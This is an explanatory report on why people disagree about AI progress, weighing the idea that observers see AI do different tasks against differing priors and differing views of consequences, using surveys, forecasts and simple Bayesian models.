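# Do people disagree about AI progress because they see AI do different tasks?

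## What people disagree about when they disagree about AI progress

Artificial intelligence (AI) has improved quickly since OpenAI released ChatGPT in 2022, but people who follow the field closely still disagree widely about how capable it is, how fast it is improving and what it will lead to. On 10 November 2026, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for a scenario called *AI 2027*, published a forecast in which all the authors expected that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive during 2027. That spring, the median expert on a large panel had predicted that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would arrive in 2050.

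These are forecasts of different things. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), the AI Futures Project's forecast, defines "Superhuman AI Researcher" as roughly the point at which a company would rather have only AI researchers than have the best human researchers in the world and no AI. This covers one occupation, and the forecast assumes that nobody deliberately slows development by much. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) defines the panel's AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. Someone could accept both dates without contradiction, because AI might excel at AI research long before it outperforms good lawyers and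 accountants at an acceptable cost.

Different definitions do not fully explain the disagreement, though. Lifland and colleagues also gave a chance of between 35% and 65% that AI will be better than top human experts at virtually all tasks, and so able to automate all white-collar work, before 2028. This milestone requires more skill than the panel's AGI. So on similar questions, Lifland and colleagues see roughly even odds within fourteen months, while the median panel member expects to wait more than twenty years. Some of that difference may be due to timing, because the panel answered in April and May, before the evidence that most changed the AI Futures Project's views.

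### Four questions

People who disagree about "AI progress" may disagree about what AI can do today, how fast that is changing, what AI will be able to do by a given date, or how it will affect the economy and people's lives. It helps to keep these four questions separate because people often treat an answer to one as an answer to another.

People using the same system disagree even about what AI can do today. When OpenAI released its model Astra in September 2026, the company suggested that AGI might have arrived or be imminent. In *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, Musser (2026) asked several researchers about this. Ben Goertzel, who took up the idea of AGI when it was unfashionable, had been using Astra and found that it lacked a creative spark and only did faster what he could already do himself. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google thinks that AGI came years ago with the first large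 language models, because they were general even when they were barely articulate. Much of this disagreement is about what “AGI” means, but Goertzel was also reporting what he saw when he tried the system on his own work.

The AI Futures Project has published two figures on the speed of AI progress that seem to point in opposite directions. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared events with their scenario in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* and found the quantitative measures moving at about 65% of the predicted pace, a figure they later raised to about 75%. By November, Lifland and colleagues wrote that AI was speeding up AI research five months ahead of the same scenario. Their evidence was an estimate by METR, an organisation that tests how much AI systems can do on their own, that the AI company Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate. METR would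 not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. Even under the most aggressive version of the AI Futures Project's own model, less than three months old, the implied speed-up had a chance of under 4%. The first comparison covers a broad set of predictions for 2025 and the second covers AI's contribution to research at one company a year later, so a reader who had seen only one of them would have a quite different idea of how fast AI was progressing from a reader who had seen only the other.

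A forecast for a given date also requires a view of how the trend will continue. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for an "Automated Coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. This is the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. In November the group used several methods to estimate when the Superhuman AI Researcher would arrive, and got dates between February 2027 and mid-2028. They were working from the same evidence, and the choice of method alone moved the date by more than a year.

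Estimates of AI's economic effect are further apart than any of these. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) collects forecasts of how much AI will add to annual economic growth over the next decade, and they range from 0.1% to 30%. The economists at both ends mostly accept that AI is already impressive.

People can easily mistake evidence about one question for evidence about another. If a chatbot gets a simple question wrong, that is evidence about what AI can do today on one kind of task. It doesn't show how fast AI is improving, since every earlier system might have failed the same question. If few hospitals have adopted AI, that matters a good deal for its economic effect but is only weak evidence about what it could do in a hospital that used it.

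### Three explanations

The sampling explanation, this report's main subject, is that lasting disagreement about AI progress comes mainly from people having seen AI do different tasks. A rival explanation is that it comes from beliefs people held before they looked at any evidence about AI. Another is that people broadly agree about what AI can do but disagree about what that will lead to.

People can also disagree about AI progress because they start from different probabilities or expect different consequences from the same capabilities. In Asterisk's *The Great Inflection*, a published debate about whether AI will bring explosive economic growth, one participant argues that the double-digit growth of East Asian economies in the 1960s and 1970s helps to rule out a very low starting probability for such accelerations. That argument doesn't refer to any AI system. Conversable Economist's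 *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) reports that the economist Charles Jones expects AI to add only modestly to total growth in the medium term. He already accepts that AI capabilities have grown very rapidly and will continue to, so another impressive demonstration would not necessarily change his forecast.

These explanations lead to different predictions. If people disagree because they have seen AI do different tasks, their views should move closer once each has seen what the other saw. If they disagree because they started with different beliefs, much of the gap should remain even then. If they disagree about the consequences of AI, they should already give similar answers about its capabilities and differ only when asked about growth or jobs. More than one explanation can apply to the same two people.

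### The basic notions

A task distribution is the mix of tasks, with their frequencies, on which someone bases a judgement about AI. Suppose that an AI system succeeds at 90% of coding tasks and 50% of editing tasks. A programmer whose requests are 80% coding and 20% editing will see an 82% success rate (0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 50). An editor whose requests are 10% coding and 90% editing will see a 54% success rate (0.1 × 90 + 0.9 × 50). Both figures are correct for the same system. If the two shared their success rates for each kind of task, each could calculate the other's overall figure by using the other's frequencies, a correction known as reweighting. Reweighting works only for tasks that somebody has tried, so the editor cannot use it to find out how well the system handles contracts if neither of them has ever given it one.

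The "jagged frontier" is the boundary between what AI does well and what it does badly. It is called jagged because tasks that look equally hard to people fall on different sides of it. Metz (2026), in *How ‘jagged intelligence’ can reframe the AI debate*, credits the related phrase "jagged intelligence" to the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy and gives a well-known example. Within months of AI systems solving five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, leading chatbots advised a man who needed to take his car to a repair shop 50 metres away to walk there. If performance rose and fell together across all tasks, it would hardly matter which ones a person saw.

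An observer's sample is the set of results that one person has seen or heard about. It includes different systems as well as different tasks, and people often do not know which system they are using. Willison (2026) pointed out in April that ChatGPT's voice mode ran on a much older and weaker model than many users would assume, with a knowledge cutoff of April 2024. New England Public Media (2026) reported that OpenAI let users of its free version send ten messages every five hours to the default model before moving them to a weaker one. Only 3% of US households pay for AI for personal use, according to CPTV's *A handful of American households pay for AI*, though that figure excludes AI that their employers pay for.

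The last part of a sample is when it was taken, and samples quickly become outdated. Metz reported that by April 2026, many of the weaknesses that Karpathy and others had pointed out in 2024 and early 2025 were gone. Someone who read about those weaknesses at the time and then stopped following the news would often be wrong to think AI still had them.

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers, so its designers choose the task distribution for everyone who uses it. Metz describes one called ARC-AGI-3, which consists of hundreds of game-like puzzles that come without instructions and that an average untrained person can solve. A score on it is evidence of how well the systems that existed on the day of the test could solve puzzles of that kind.

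In probability theory, a prior is the probability a person gives a hypothesis before seeing a piece of evidence, and a posterior is the probability they give it afterwards. Expressed as odds, the posterior is the prior multiplied by how many times more likely the evidence would be if the hypothesis were true than if it were false. Suppose a doubter thinks there is a 10% chance, or odds of 1 to 9, that AI will be able to do most office work within five years, and an enthusiast thinks there is a 50% chance, or odds of 1 to 1. Both then see a new result that they consider four times as likely if the hypothesis is true as if it is false. The doubter's odds become 4 to 9, which is about 31%, and the enthusiast's become 4 to 1, which is 80%.

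Both have updated correctly on the evidence, yet they are now 49 percentage points apart instead of 40. A second independent result of the same strength takes them to 64% and 94%, and a third to 88% and 98%. So differences in priors can keep people apart through a fair amount of shared evidence, and the gap in percentage points may even widen for a while, but enough evidence narrows it, provided that both sides agree on how strong each piece is. But people who accept the same test result often dispute whether it should count for a factor of four or for almost nothing.

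Superforecasters are generalist forecasters whose probability estimates have been highly accurate on questions that have since been resolved. They are useful in this dispute because they have that record and most of them did not earn it by working on AI.

### How unequal exposure is

The sampling explanation requires that people differ a great deal in what they have seen of AI, and surveys of American workers show that they do. Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that in August 2026 16% of US employees used AI daily in their jobs, 32% used it at least a few times a week and 53% at least a few times a year. The other 47% used it less often or never. Daily use was 44% in technology, 29% in finance, 24% in professional services and between 8% and 17% in the other seven industries.

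Users also use AI for different tasks. In Gallup's second-quarter survey, people most often used AI for writing, research and problem-solving, but those who used it for coding and automation reported the largest productivity gains (Kemp, 2026, *Organizational AI Adoption Jumps Six Points*). In November, Kemp (2026) added in *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* that frequent users say they now spend less time searching and writing, and that most notice no change in collaboration or mental effort.

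The benefits of AI at work are more concentrated than its use. In *AI and Time at Work*, Lazer, Uslu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 20,275 US workers in the summer of 2026 and found that 8% of workers accounted for half of all the hours people said AI saved them. They also asked whether AI was making people in the respondent's line of work more productive. Of those who used AI for work at least once a month, 51% said yes, compared with 10% of other workers. The sampling explanation predicts this gap, but the gap is weak evidence for it. Workers whose jobs suit AI have more reason both to use it and to think well of it, and people who expect little from AI may never try it.

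People's exposure to AI is also changing fast. *Near-daily AI use among US adults has more than doubled* (Edelman, 2026) reports that the share of US adults using AI at least six days a week rose from 8% in March 2026 to 19% in August. *About a quarter of U.S. adults use chatbots daily* (Pew Research Center, 2026) reports that 24% used chatbots daily in February and 51% did not use them at all. Differences in question wording probably explain much of the gap between the February and March figures, so the rise within a single poll is more trustworthy than either poll's level. That rise means that many of the people now using AI almost every day were not doing so in the spring and have little to compare the current systems with.

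All of these surveys cover workers or the general public. Nearly all members of a panel of AI scientists, industry leaders and economists have presumably used a chatbot. If differences in exposure divide them, the differences must be in how recently they used AI and what they used it for, such as a week's worth of programming or only a paragraph to tidy.

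## The case that observers judge from different tasks

In April 2026 Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who later led AI at Tesla, wrote on X that there was "a growing gap in understanding of AI capability". His post describes two groups. One had tried the free version of ChatGPT in the previous year and based their view of AI on it. They laughed at its mistakes and watched videos of its voice mode failing simple questions. The other group paid for the newest agents, AI systems that carry out long computer tasks by themselves, and used them professionally for programming, mathematics and research. They had watched agents solve programming problems that would normally take days or weeks, and they took both AI's abilities and its rate of improvement much more seriously.

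Karpathy thought the two groups were talking past each other, since both were accurately reporting what they had seen. In the passage Willison quoted, OpenAI's voice mode fumbles the simplest questions, while the best coding agent it sells spends an hour coherently restructuring an entire code base.

Karpathy, who wrote the post, is firmly in one of the groups. Axios' *The three realities of AI* (2026) reports that he was spending 16 hours a day giving commands to teams of agents. He joked that people like him were the most prone to "AI Psychosis", but he clearly thought they had the better view of where AI was going.

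### Which system and which tasks

Karpathy's post attributes the gap to people using different systems and giving them different tasks. He pointed out that even someone who paid $200 a month for the best models would see less dramatic progress if they used them for search, writing and advice. AI had improved most at technical work, partly because developers can train it most easily on tasks whose results a computer can check, and partly because businesses pay well for technical work.

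These causes differ in who is mistaken. Someone who judges today's AI by last year's free chatbot is out of date, and a user of the newest system knows better. But if one person has used the newest system only to write emails and another has used it only to write code, each has accurate, current evidence about their own task and almost none about the other's, so neither has the better view of AI as a whole.

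OpenAI's figures suggest that few people use its most capable products. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* reported that ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users and more than 50 million consumer subscribers, or about one subscriber for every 18 users. In December, DoNews's *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*, citing Bloomberg, reported more than 1.2 billion weekly users and more than 100 million paying users. Most paying users do not seem to use OpenAI's agents. OpenAI said in September that ChatGPT Work and Codex, its products for delegating work to AI, had more than 35 million weekly users, about 3% of ChatGPT's total (IT之家's *OpenAI宣布ChatGPT周活跃用户超12亿，AI加速走向工作场景*, 2026).

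People also use chatbots mostly for everyday tasks. OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* found in 2025 that three-quarters of conversations were about practical guidance, finding information or writing, and that coding was a niche use. Those three uses still led in the second quarter of 2026, according to OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026). These data leave out Codex and company accounts, so they probably understate technical use, as OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) acknowledges. By contrast, coding was the most common use of Anthropic's chatbot, Claude.ai, in February 2026, at 35%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's new data shows AI skill builds over time*.

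Companies also differ widely in how much they use AI. OpenAI's *Enterprise signals* compared the 10% of firms that use its AI most with the 10% in the middle. By the summer of 2026, the top group was generating 8.3 times as much AI output per active user as the middle group, up from 2.6 times in January. So two office workers who both say they use ChatGPT at work may have very different amounts of experience with it.

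People who use AI for different tasks also tend to use different systems. Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026) found that Opus, the company's most capable class of model in the data, handled 54% of sessions in the programming agent Claude Code but only 10% of conversations in chat and in Cowork, an agent for office work. A survey that only compared programmers with other users would therefore not separate the effect of their tasks from the effect of the systems they use.

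Karpathy's post leaves out the user's skill. Anthropic's *Economic Index March 2026 report* (2026) found that people who had used Claude for longer attempted more valuable tasks and were more likely to get a successful response. Two people could therefore give the same system the same task, word it differently and form different opinions of AI.

### A model of two observers

A simple model with invented numbers shows how far the choice of tasks alone could divide two people who reason well. Suppose they are equally good at using the same AI system, which succeeds at 90% of technical tasks and 50% of everyday ones, as in the earlier example of the programmer and the editor. A "technical observer" who gives it 90% technical tasks and 10% everyday ones sees it succeed 86% of the time. An "everyday observer" who gives it the reverse mix sees it succeed 54% of the time.

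Each person wants to know how often AI succeeds and treats the answer as a single number. They start with identical flat priors, so they consider every success rate from 0% to 100% equally likely. Statisticians write such a belief as Beta(a, b), and its average, a ÷ (a + b), is the person's best estimate. A flat prior is Beta(1, 1). Each success the person sees adds one to a, and each failure adds one to b.

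After 100 tasks, the technical observer has seen 86 successes, so they estimate 87 ÷ 102, or 85%. The everyday observer has seen 54 successes and estimates 55 ÷ 102, or 54%. After 1,000 tasks, their estimates are 86% and 54%.

The two observers start with the same belief and update correctly on every result, but ten times as much evidence makes each of them more certain without bringing their estimates closer. Between the 100th and the 1,000th task, the standard deviation of each observer's belief, which measures its uncertainty, falls from 3.5 to 1.1 percentage points for the technical observer and from 4.9 to 1.6 for the everyday observer. By then, each has strong grounds for thinking that the other is badly wrong.

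Suppose instead that two people have different priors but watch the same tasks. An optimist starts with Beta(18, 2) and expects AI to succeed 90% of the time, while a pessimist starts with Beta(2, 18) and expects 10%. Both watch one AI system succeed at 70% of the tasks. After 100 tasks, the optimist's estimate is 88 ÷ 120, or 73%, and the pessimist's is 72 ÷ 120, or 60%. After 1,000 tasks, their estimates are 70% and 69%.

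| | Before any tasks | After 100 tasks | After 1,000 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same prior, different tasks (technical and everyday observer) | 50% and 50% | 85% and 54% | 86% and 54% |
| Different priors, same tasks (optimist and pessimist) | 90% and 10% | 73% and 60% | 70% and 69% |

After n shared tasks, the gap between the optimist and the pessimist is 16 ÷ (20 + n). It starts at 80 percentage points, falls to 5 after 300 tasks and keeps shrinking towards zero. The gap between the technical and the everyday observer is 0.32n ÷ (n + 2), which starts at zero, rises quickly to almost 32 points and stays there. If people with years of experience of AI still disagree about how well it works, different tasks are a more natural explanation under this model than different starting points.

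As with the doubter and the enthusiast, that conclusion depends on both people agreeing how strong the evidence is. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) describes a proof by the economists Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz that people can keep disagreeing even after seeing unlimited shared evidence, if they are slightly unsure how it was produced. Results that convince one person may seem uninformative to the other, who then keeps their original belief. For example, someone who suspects that developers trained an AI system on the answers to a test will learn little from watching it pass that test a thousand times.

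The technical and the everyday observer can easily settle their disagreement if they have kept records by type of task. In the first 100 tasks, the technical observer saw AI succeed at 81 of 90 technical tasks and 5 of 10 everyday ones. The everyday observer saw it succeed at 9 of 10 technical tasks and 45 of 90 everyday ones. Both saw success rates of 90% on technical tasks and 50% on everyday ones, so they already agreed about how good AI was at each type. If they reweight their results to an even mix of the two, both get 70%.

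Reweighting is less reliable here than it looks, because each observer has only ten tasks of one type. One more success would have raised the technical observer's success rate on everyday tasks from 50% to 60% and the reweighted estimate from 70% to 75%. The two observers would do better to pool their results, which would give them 100 tasks of each type.

The even mix is also just one of many possible mixes. Someone asking how AI will affect a software company should give technical tasks more weight than someone asking how it will affect a retired couple. Two people who accept the same success rates but want different mixes are asking different questions about AI.

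### How the observers see progress

The model also applies to disagreement about how fast AI is improving. Suppose that a year ago AI succeeded at 50% of technical tasks and 40% of everyday ones. The technical observer saw a success rate of 49% then and sees 86% now, a gain of 37 percentage points. The everyday observer saw 41% then and sees 54% now, a gain of 13 points. The rates they saw a year ago were only 8 points apart, so they had little to disagree about then.

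Their forecasts would also differ. If each extended their own trend in a straight line, the technical observer would expect AI to stop failing in about four and a half months, and the everyday observer in about three and a half years. Nobody should forecast this crudely, but both observers used the same method on accurate data.

These numbers also show why it is hard to say how much of a gap comes from the system and how much from the tasks. Suppose the everyday observer still uses last year's system and sees a success rate of 41%, 45 points below the technical observer's 86%. Switching to the newest system would raise the everyday observer's rate to 54%, closing 13 points of the gap. Keeping the old system but taking on the technical observer's tasks would raise it to 49%, closing 8 points. Doing both would close all 45 points, more than twice the sum of the separate changes, because the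 new system improved mainly at technical tasks. So a sceptic who subscribes to the newest system but asks for the usual recipes and emails may still not see why others are excited.

There is some evidence that people's opinions change with what they see. One example is Karpathy, whose statements on AI agents Willison (2026) has collected. In October 2025, Karpathy said in an interview that agents "just don't work" and that it would take about a decade to fix them. In February 2026, he wrote that coding agents "basically didn't work before December and basically work since". The systems had changed in those four months, while his general outlook probably had not changed much.

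The two statements are about slightly different things, though. In October Karpathy was mostly talking about agents that could replace an employee, which would need to remember what people told them and use a computer like a person. The comparison is fairer for coding alone, because he also said then that coding agents had been unhelpful on nanochat, his project for building a small chatbot from scratch. He explained that they were very good at standard code, which has many examples on the internet, but kept misunderstanding his unusual code. So two programmers using the same agent that autumn could have reached different conclusions, depending on how unusual their code was.

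A survey counts against the idea that people expect different rates of progress because they have seen different tasks. Anthropic asked roughly 9,700 Claude users what share of their work tasks AI could do entirely by itself today, and what share they expected it to be able to do in 12 months. People in occupations where AI already does more gave higher figures for today, but they expected about the same increase over the next year as people in other occupations. Software engineers and construction managers, for example, expected similar progress in their own fields. If people projected forward the progress they had seen, as in the example of 37 and 13 points, the engineers should have expected more than the managers.

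The survey may understate the differences. Respondents chose between five bands, from "almost none" to "nearly all", so people who already gave a high answer had less room to go higher. Anthropic also excluded anyone with fewer than five sessions in the study period, which left out many of the occasional users Karpathy had in mind. Even so, there is currently better evidence that the sampling explanation accounts for disagreement about what AI can do today than for disagreement about how fast it will improve.

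### The argument in four premises

The sampling explanation can account for lasting disagreement about AI only if four things are true:

1. AI performs much better at some kinds of task than at others.
2. Observers have seen or heard about very different tasks.
3. Observers base their beliefs about AI on those tasks.
4. Observers do not correct for the tasks that they have not seen.

In the model, the gap between the two observers is the difference between their shares of technical tasks multiplied by the difference between AI's success rates, or 0.8 × 40 = 32 percentage points. If both differences were half as large, the gap would be only 8 points. If each observer also corrected halfway towards the result for an even mix, it would fall to 4 points, which few people would argue about. So the explanation works only if all four premises are largely true.

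Premise 1 supports the explanation only if AI is better at the tasks that some people mostly do than at the tasks that other people mostly do. Suppose instead that AI were excellent at some programming tasks and hopeless at others, and equally mixed at writing. Its performance would be very uneven, but programmers and editors would see about the same success rate overall.

Reports from other people may weaken premise 2. Someone who has never written code can read that AI solves programming problems, and a programmer can watch the video of the voice mode failing. If people saw a balanced set of such reports, their samples would differ much less than their jobs do. But the reports may not be balanced if their friends and colleagues mostly pass on AI's failures or mostly its successes.

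On premise 3, Anthropic found that people who more often handed Claude whole tasks, instead of working through them with it, thought AI could do more of their work. The same was true of people who did more of their sessions in Claude Code. Anthropic pointed out that the causation could run in either direction, as it could in the earlier surveys of workers.

The survey asked people about their own work, so their different answers aren't disagreements. If a software engineer says AI can do most of an engineer's tasks and a construction manager says it can do few of a manager's, both may be right. They start to disagree when each draws a conclusion about AI in general, which is the step premise 4 addresses.

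Premise 4 could hold even though the correction takes only a few lines of arithmetic. People may not think to make it, because they often generalise from what they have seen without asking how they came to see it. They may also lack the data, if they have never tried one of the two types of task.

Missing data alone would not make a careful person confidently wrong, though. If the everyday observer had seen no technical tasks, knew that this mattered, and used a flat prior for those tasks, they would estimate 50% with a standard deviation of 29 points, which amounts to not knowing. Two people can be as confident as the observers in the model only if at least one of them treats their own tasks as typical.

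### What would tell it apart from its rivals

Probability theory gives a reason to find lasting disagreement surprising. In 1976 the mathematician Robert Aumann studied people who start with the same prior, learn different things and update by the rules of probability. Scott Aaronson's *The Complexity of Agreement* explains that if two such people keep telling each other their current estimates, and there are finitely many possibilities, they must eventually reach the same estimate, even if they never share their evidence. People have been telling each other their opinions of AI for years, so anyone who attributes their disagreement to having seen different tasks has to explain why these exchanges haven't ended it.

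One answer is that Aumann's result only holds if each person trusts the other to reason well. The technical observer may hear an estimate of 54% and conclude that the everyday observer is bad at using AI, while the everyday observer may attribute the 86% estimate to hype. In both cases, the listener ignores real information about tasks they had not tried.

Aaronson also asks why people's priors differ, and suggests different careers, friends or even kindergarten teachers. If those count as evidence, people differ only in their experiences, not their priors. But then "different samples" could explain any disagreement, and nobody could test the explanation. To keep it testable, a sample has to include only the results from AI systems that someone has seen or heard about. Their beliefs about technology in general, or about how earlier inventions turned out, belong to their prior.

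The most direct test is to have people try each other's kinds of tasks. In the model, if each observer tries another 100 tasks from the other's mix, each will have seen 140 successes in 200 tasks and both will estimate 70%. If the observers disagree because of their tasks, the technical observer should become less impressed with AI and the everyday observer more impressed. If they disagree because one of them uses an old system, only that person should change their mind much. An experiment would have to give both people the same system and some practice with it, or they could still disagree because of differences in skill.

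Swapping tasks would not bring the optimist and the pessimist closer together, because they have already seen the same 100 tasks and are still 13 points apart. It also would not help people who disagree only about consequences.

Another test is to compare people who see AI do the same tasks. If people disagree mainly because they see different tasks, two programmers who use the same agent on the same code should largely agree about how good it is. There are signs that they don't always agree. In June, Willison (2026) discussed an essay by the engineer Charity Majors about software teams divided between AI enthusiasts and sceptics. The sceptics worry that when a team ships code faster than its engineers can read it, the software becomes less reliable and nobody understands it any more. Majors wrote that "no natural feedback loop" connects the two sides.

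Colleagues who work on the same things may still disagree about AI because they see different results of that work. The enthusiast sees a new feature working on the day it ships, and the sceptic gets called out at night when it breaks two months later. This may well be true of many teams, but the explanation can't be tested if someone can always find such a difference after discovering a disagreement. To test it, researchers would need to record what people had seen before asking them what they thought.

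An easier test is to ask narrower questions. The technical and the everyday observer are 32 points apart on how often AI succeeds, but they would give the same answers if asked separately about technical and everyday tasks. If people disagree because they see AI do different tasks, much of the disagreement should disappear when the question names the tasks, whereas disagreement that comes from their priors should often remain.

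Changes over time could also help separate the explanations. If people disagree because they see different tasks, disagreement should grow while AI improves faster at technical tasks than at everyday ones, as it did in the model when the gap went from 8 points to 32. It should shrink if performance on everyday tasks catches up. If people disagree because they have different priors, their views should usually converge as shared evidence builds up, whichever tasks AI is improving at.

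Some people would still disagree about AI even if they had seen it do the same tasks. Besides Karpathy's two camps, Axios describes a third, the "resisters", who understand AI, think they know where it is heading and want no part of it. A resister and an enthusiast could agree about which tasks AI can do and still disagree about whether anyone should build it. Axios doesn't estimate how many people belong to each camp.

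There are also important tasks that hardly anyone has seen AI attempt. In a 2026 review of the evidence on AGI, the podcaster Rob Wiblin argues that one of the four biggest unresolved questions is how far AI's success at clean, well-defined tasks carries over to messy real-world work. The best attempts to measure this are still odd experiments, such as a simulated vending machine business and a real café where an AI manager deals with staff, suppliers and government paperwork. Two forecasters can study all these experiments and still expect very different things from AI in a hospital or a ministry. Neither has results from those places, so they have to rely on what they already believed about how such work gets done and how technologies spread.

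## The case that observers start from different beliefs

When forecasters have no results from the places that matter, their forecasts depend on what they already believed. Asterisk's *Why can’t technologists and economists agree on AI?* (August 2026) attributes the disagreement mainly to such starting beliefs. The essay is credited only to the magazine, but its author is almost certainly Matt Clancy, an economist who studies innovation. The author is a sceptic who took part in Asterisk's 2023 debate on explosive growth, and Hear This Idea's *Tamay Besiroglu on Explosive Growth from AI* names the two debaters as Clancy and Besiroglu, who defended the case for explosive growth.

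### Why years of argument have changed few minds

Clancy asks why technologists and economists still disagree when each side has published its case at length. Nearly all the economists expect AI's effect on growth to stay below 3% a year, while technologists expect much more, up to 30%. Clancy finds that people are still making the arguments they made in 2023, about bottlenecks, the spread of new technology and the limits of intelligence. The two sides came no closer even in a forecasting tournament and a later study that gave them good reasons to understand each other.

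He answers that the arguments are weak. Strong evidence should change people's minds a lot and weak evidence only a little, so a long exchange of weak arguments should leave most people roughly where they began. In Asterisk, Clancy attributes those starting beliefs to a lifetime of evidence, almost none of it directly about AI.

He admits that this comes close to being true by definition. If an argument counts as weak because it persuades nobody, its weakness cannot explain that. So he looks at the arguments themselves, beginning with a 2026 model of economic growth by the economists Jones and Tonetti. In the model, AI does a growing share of the tasks that people do, including coming up with new ideas. Jones and Tonetti fitted it to several decades of data on automation and then simulated the future under different assumptions. Growth passes 20% a year and keeps accelerating in some simulations,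 and carries on much as before in others.

The future this model predicts depends on its assumptions, so a reader can accept every equation and still not know which future to expect. An economist who doubts that AI will transform growth can choose cautious assumptions, and a technologist can choose less cautious ones. The model helps them see what they disagree about, but it gives neither much reason to change their mind.

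### How far weak evidence should move someone

The odds arithmetic used earlier for the doubter and the enthusiast illustrates Clancy's point. Suppose an economist thinks AI has a 5% chance of transforming the economy quickly, and a technologist thinks it has a 50% chance. Both then learn something they consider twice as likely if the transformation is coming as if it is not. The economist's odds rise from 1:19 to 2:19, or about 10%, and the technologist's rise from 1:1 to 2:1, or about 67%. The table shows how their estimates change as they receive more independent pieces of evidence of the same strength.

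| Pieces of evidence | Economist | Technologist | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 50% | 45 |
| 1 | 10% | 67% | 57 |
| 2 | 17% | 80% | 63 |
| 3 | 30% | 89% | 59 |
| 4 | 46% | 94% | 48 |
| 5 | 63% | 97% | 34 |

The economist needs five pieces of evidence to get past 50%, and the gap between their probabilities again widens before it narrows. The technologist's odds are 19 times the economist's in every row, because shared evidence doesn't change that ratio. The ratio matters less as both of them approach certainty.

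Finding five pieces of evidence is harder than it may sound, because they have to be independent and point the same way. Five essays that extrapolate the same trend are worth little more than one. If every argument that doubles the odds is matched by one that halves them, both people end the debate with the beliefs they started with, and each may think the other stubborn.

Starting beliefs matter much less when people can count results. The optimist and the pessimist in the previous section began 80 percentage points apart on how often AI succeeds, but were within 5 points after seeing the same 300 tasks. Nobody can watch 300 economies adopt advanced AI, so if Clancy is right, starting beliefs should divide people more over what AI will do to the world than over what it can do today. His examples are all about economic growth, which makes them weaker evidence about disputes over AI's abilities.

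### Where the starting beliefs come from

Many people start from the belief that new technologies change the world slowly. Electricity and the internet both took decades to change how people live. The economists Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, call themselves "extremely bullish on AI" and think an explosion in its capabilities has already begun. They still expect economic growth to respond only after long and variable lags, and consider 4–5% a year a reasonable forecast for the next 10 to 15 years.

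Others start from the long history of growth. In the 2023 Asterisk debate, the case for explosive growth included the point that early farming societies probably grew much faster than the hunter-gatherers before them. The argument is that growth has sped up dramatically before, so the possibility of 20% growth should be considered on its merits. Still others compare AI to a new species rather than a new tool. More intelligent species usually displace others, as humans displaced many large animals, so people who make this comparison would be surprised if advanced AI changed little.

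These people may know the same history but disagree about which parts of it are relevant. Suppose the economist counts 18 major technologies, none of which made growth explode. With the flat prior from the previous section, 18 failures and no successes give an estimate of 1 ÷ 20, or 5%. The technologist thinks none of the 18 is enough like AI to count, so the technologist's estimate stays at the flat prior's 50%. That is a poor default for dramatic claims, since the same reasoning would give a 50% chance to growth of 30% a year and also to growth of 300%. But counting the electric motor as a precedent for a machine that can do research is also debatable.

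Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, argue that many disputes about AI's future come from different beliefs about how technology changes over time, more than from different views of AI itself. They describe the inventor Ray Kurzweil's view that each technology grows quickly and then levels off, but the next one builds on it and rises more steeply, so overall progress keeps accelerating. Someone who studies one technology at a time will therefore expect different things from AI than someone who studies the whole series.

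Fisher and Severini also describe a much older forecast by the historian Henry Adams. In 1904 he noticed that coal extraction doubled at regular intervals and derived a "Law of Acceleration" from it. He later predicted that technological progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. A person who knows of several such forecasts has a reason, unrelated to what any AI system can do, to start with a low probability that a similar forecast about AI is right.

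The philosopher Dan Williams (2026) gives a sceptic's version of the same caution in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*. He examines the view that AI will soon automate AI research, quickly become far more capable than any human and transform the world shortly afterwards. His first reason for doubt is a low prior, since crazy things rarely happen and this would be the largest and fastest transformation in human history.

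But Williams thinks that people who hold this view deserve a good deal of credit. Measured by how long a skilled person takes, the length of software tasks that the best AI systems can complete half the time has doubled about every seven months since 2019, and every three to four months since 2024. AI found thousands of unknown security flaws in widely used software in 2026, and a mathematician working with Anthropic's Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. A scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo wrote in 2021 about AI up to 2026 has also held up surprisingly well.

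Williams concludes that the enthusiasts are right about where AI is heading, but doubts that it will get there as fast or go as far as they expect. He knows of no decisive argument against them even on speed, and thinks sceptics must accept that the enthusiasts could be right. He is only one writer, but his position is what one would expect from the odds. Evidence about AI's abilities is now strong enough to overcome a sceptical prior, while evidence about how quickly the world will change is still weak.

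A cautious person can keep the same standard of evidence for a decade and still end up with a very different forecast. Stefan Schubert has some conservative instincts and prefers clear trends to speculation. Five or ten years ago, that may have been a reason to expect human-level AI to take a long time, but in *The tables have turned on AI sceptics*, Schubert (2026) is no longer sure that it is.

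People may also use "priors" to mean more than probabilities. The Center for Global Development's *Cutting Through the Noise* presents a list of "AI priors", written after many policy conversations in which someone said "You don't get it" and had to explain a whole worldview. The list mixes assumptions and mental models with opinions based on values. Evidence can change the assumptions, but two people who want different things from AI may still want them whatever AI turns out to do.

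### When rational people should agree

Robert Aumann proved in *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976) that if two people have the same prior, and their posteriors for an event are common knowledge, then those posteriors are equal. Common knowledge means that both people know something, each knows that the other knows it, and so on without end.

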